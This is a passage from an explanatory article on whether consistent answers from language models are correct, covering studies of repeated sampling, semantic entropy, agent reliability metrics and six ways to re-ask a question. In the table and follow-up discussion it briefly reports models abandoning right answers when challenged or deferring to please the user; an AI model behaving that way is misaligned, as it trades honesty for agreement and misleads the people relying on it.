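For two lists of 20, an overlap of 0.14 means that they share about five genes. The three models were equally stable, but their accuracy ranged from perfect to zero, so a user who saw only the repeated outputs could not have told the perfect list from the other two. In another part of the study, Claude was again consistent, but the 20 gene names it returned in each run were not in the data table it had been given. It also failed the simplest task, which was to list the genes below a significance threshold, so it may not have read the table properly. The experiment used a single dataset, so it can't show how common such failures are.

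A much larger test shows how often consistent answers to hard questions are wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people collected for a graduate course, with 50 runs per question. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs for 77% of the questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but reached that level of agreement less often, and when it did, it was wrong 36% of the time. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy in every comparison, but the correlations were weak to moderate, between 0.20 and 0.59.

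The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact version of each model. Ding repeated part of the test with fixed model versions and a single prompt, and GPT-4.1 again gave the same answer more often than the smaller model did but was no more accurate. This matters because companies use agreement between answers to decide which answers to accept automatically, which to pass to a more expensive model, and when to treat a verdict from several AI judges as settled.

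Agreement between answers fails most clearly as a sign of correctness when a model repeats one mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that had the same meaning in all 15 samples and in the greedy answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 88% at separating right answers from errors that varied, but 46% at separating them from these constant errors, which is no better than guessing. This follows from how the researchers selected the errors, since answers that never vary in meaning have no semantic entropy. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the constant ones. As models improve, the errors that remain may therefore be harder to catch by asking again.

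Reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, and sampled eight answers per problem. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same:

C = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / [n × (n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and n(a) is how many of them were answer a. If four of six wrong answers are "B" and two are "C", the result is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or about 0.47. Reasoning raised this value in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, for example, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the 8-billion-parameter model.

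The reasoning models were still the better choice because they made fewer errors. Averaged over the ten comparisons, models with reasoning got fewer than half of their samples right on 13.6% of problems, compared with 36.9% for models without it. But when a reasoning model makes the same claim three times, the third time is not strong new evidence. Giving more weight to confident answers did not significantly improve on a plain vote in any of 280 tests.

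### Reliability in agents

Repeated runs matter more when a model acts on its answers. In an agent, a model uses tools such as a web browser or a booking database over many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files, and τ-bench has 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks that remained after faulty ones were removed. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the setting was available.

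For a task that an agent completes in a share p of its runs, the outcome consistency is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

The overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04, so the measure penalises even one odd result heavily. It needs to stand next to accuracy, because a useless agent can have a perfect score. (A preprint of the study miscalculated this measure, and the final version corrects it.)

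To measure robustness to wording, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with abbreviations and typing errors:

prompt robustness = accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with the original wording

They capped the ratio at 1. Because it compares averages, it misses any tasks gained and lost that cancel out.

In Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of results from the same project, GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the tasks, with an outcome consistency of 0.795. If its chance of success had been 60.3% on every task, its expected consistency over five runs would have been only about 0.23, so it must have mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks each time. Its prompt robustness was 0.872, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 53% with the paraphrases.

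Reliability improved more slowly than accuracy across the models, which were released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, while the combined reliability score, which also covers recovery from technical faults and the accuracy of a model's stated confidence, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The newest leading models handled paraphrases somewhat better, but several models still lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that when an agent can search the whole web, a slight misreading can lead to an entirely different search.

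Models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but on the GAIA benchmark they have not become noticeably better at identifying which tasks they got wrong. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to which questions to ask again.

These trends come from two benchmarks, each run with one agent program. The comparison is between different scales, so it can't give an exact ratio of progress. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, the researchers call their findings tentative. The newest models tested are from spring 2026.

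### Six ways to ask again

A person with one doubtful answer rarely wants to run 50 samples. The table compares six things they can do instead.

| Way of asking again | Problem it addresses | What it can make worse |
|---|---|---|
| A follow-up in the same conversation | A slip the model can find by checking its work | The model may defend a visible wrong answer, or drop a right one if the follow-up sounds like an objection |
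| The same question in a fresh conversation | Influence of the model's earlier replies | The model loses useful details, and any fault in the wording remains |
| The complete question, restated | Requirements spread over several messages | The user may leave out a detail or include an earlier mistake as fact |
| The opposite question | A tendency towards "yes" or "no" | Inexact opposites can produce false contradictions |
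| The answer presented as someone else's | Reluctance to revise its own answer | The model may defer to the supposed author or look for faults to please the user |
| An outside check | Errors the model repeats every time | A check that shares the error creates false confidence |

A follow-up works best when it gives the model something specific to check. The pointed question about the car wash led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to correct almost all of its wrong advice, whereas a bare "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon more than half of its right answers. A request such as "Recalculate the total from the original figures" has the model redo the work without suggesting that the answer was wrong. However, users can ask a pointed question only if they already suspect where the mistake is.

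Asking again in a new conversation hides the earlier answer from the model, so the next answer is closer to an independent draw. This matters because Gemma never changed an answer it could see unless it received advice. Instructions saved in the user's account may still carry over, which can push both answers the same way. The new conversation also lacks the user's earlier explanations, which many follow-up messages depend on. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when a model should see its earlier replies. A user can make the same decision by copying over only the relevant parts.

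Restating the complete question solves the problem of lost details, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. It is better to do so in a new session, because in sharded conversations, repeating all the pieces at the end recovered only about half of the performance GPT-4o had lost. Huang and colleagues cite a method by Khalid and colleagues that automatically rewrites the user's earlier messages as a single prompt and leaves out the model's replies. It did better than the full history in mathematics and programming, though only in artificial conversations. A user who writes the summary by hand should include the requirements and leave out the model's conclusions, since "given that the API can't do this" would carry a wrong answer into the new session.

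Asking whether a plan is unsafe as well as whether it is safe can expose a bias that repetition would miss. A model that says "yes" to almost everything will answer the first question consistently over many runs. Claude Sonnet 5's contradictory "yes" answers were detectable only because the researcher had asked about both options. The two questions belong in separate conversations, because seeing an earlier "yes" or "no" shifts the model's next answer. A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. Asking the model to compare the options and give reasons before a verdict will often be more useful than either yes/no question.

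The evidence is mixed on whether crediting an answer to someone else changes how a model judges it. Crediting Gemma's answer to another model removed its bias, but in the newer test with worked solutions, changing the named author made little difference. How the user introduces the answer probably also matters. "I think the answer is 12" encourages agreement, and "My careless colleague says it is 12" encourages criticism. A neutral version would be "Here is a proposed solution. Check each step and say whether the result is correct."

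**Outside check.** The other five methods all rely on the same model, so none can reliably catch an error the model makes every time. For the gene lists, a statistical program gave the reference ranking. A calculator shows that 13 × 745 is not 9,677. OpenAI's documentation would have settled the two colleagues' disagreement faster than a third query to ChatGPT.

Another model is a weaker outside check, but it can help. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer every time. They also trained a small classifier to detect such errors in a Qwen model's answers. Its score rose from 82.5% to 87.9% when it could also use Llama-3.1-70B's internal activations as that model read the answer. But two models that agree may have learned the same misconception from similar text. Ding found that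 GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option more often than chance would explain.

These six methods were tested in separate experiments with different models and tasks, so they can't be ranked from this evidence. They also work well together. A reasonable routine is to ask the complete question in neutral words in a fresh conversation, then ask it in another fresh conversation with a different neutral wording. If a model gives its most common answer 95% of the time, two such queries will disagree in 9.5% of cases. If it gives two answers equally often, the queries will still agree half the time, so agreement is only mildly reassuring. Disagreement is a clear warning that the answer is unsettled.

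### When one query is enough

One query is enough when the user can check the result directly. If a program passes a thorough set of tests, or a proof checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter how many other attempts would have failed. A single verified success also shows that a model can do a task, but finding out whether it does so reliably takes many runs.

One query is also enough when several answers would be acceptable. If someone wants a name for a cat or a first draft of an invitation, it doesn't matter that another run might have produced a different one.

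Whether to ask a factual question again depends on how often the model is right and how much harm a mistake would do. In Loo's mathematics test, three attempts instead of one raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. If each attempt costs the same, the two extra attempts are worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer is worth at least 170 times the price of a query. Avoiding a wrong drug dose is easily worth that much, but avoiding a wrong answer in a pub quiz probably wouldn't be. Even so, it is better to check a dose with a pharmacist or an official reference than to ask the model again, because three matching answers could all contain the same error.

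A single query is least informative on contested judgements and hard specialist questions, where the model is most likely to give competing answers similar probabilities. A claim about the model itself, such as "it holds this opinion", is about the whole distribution of its answers, so testing it requires several wordings and several runs of each.
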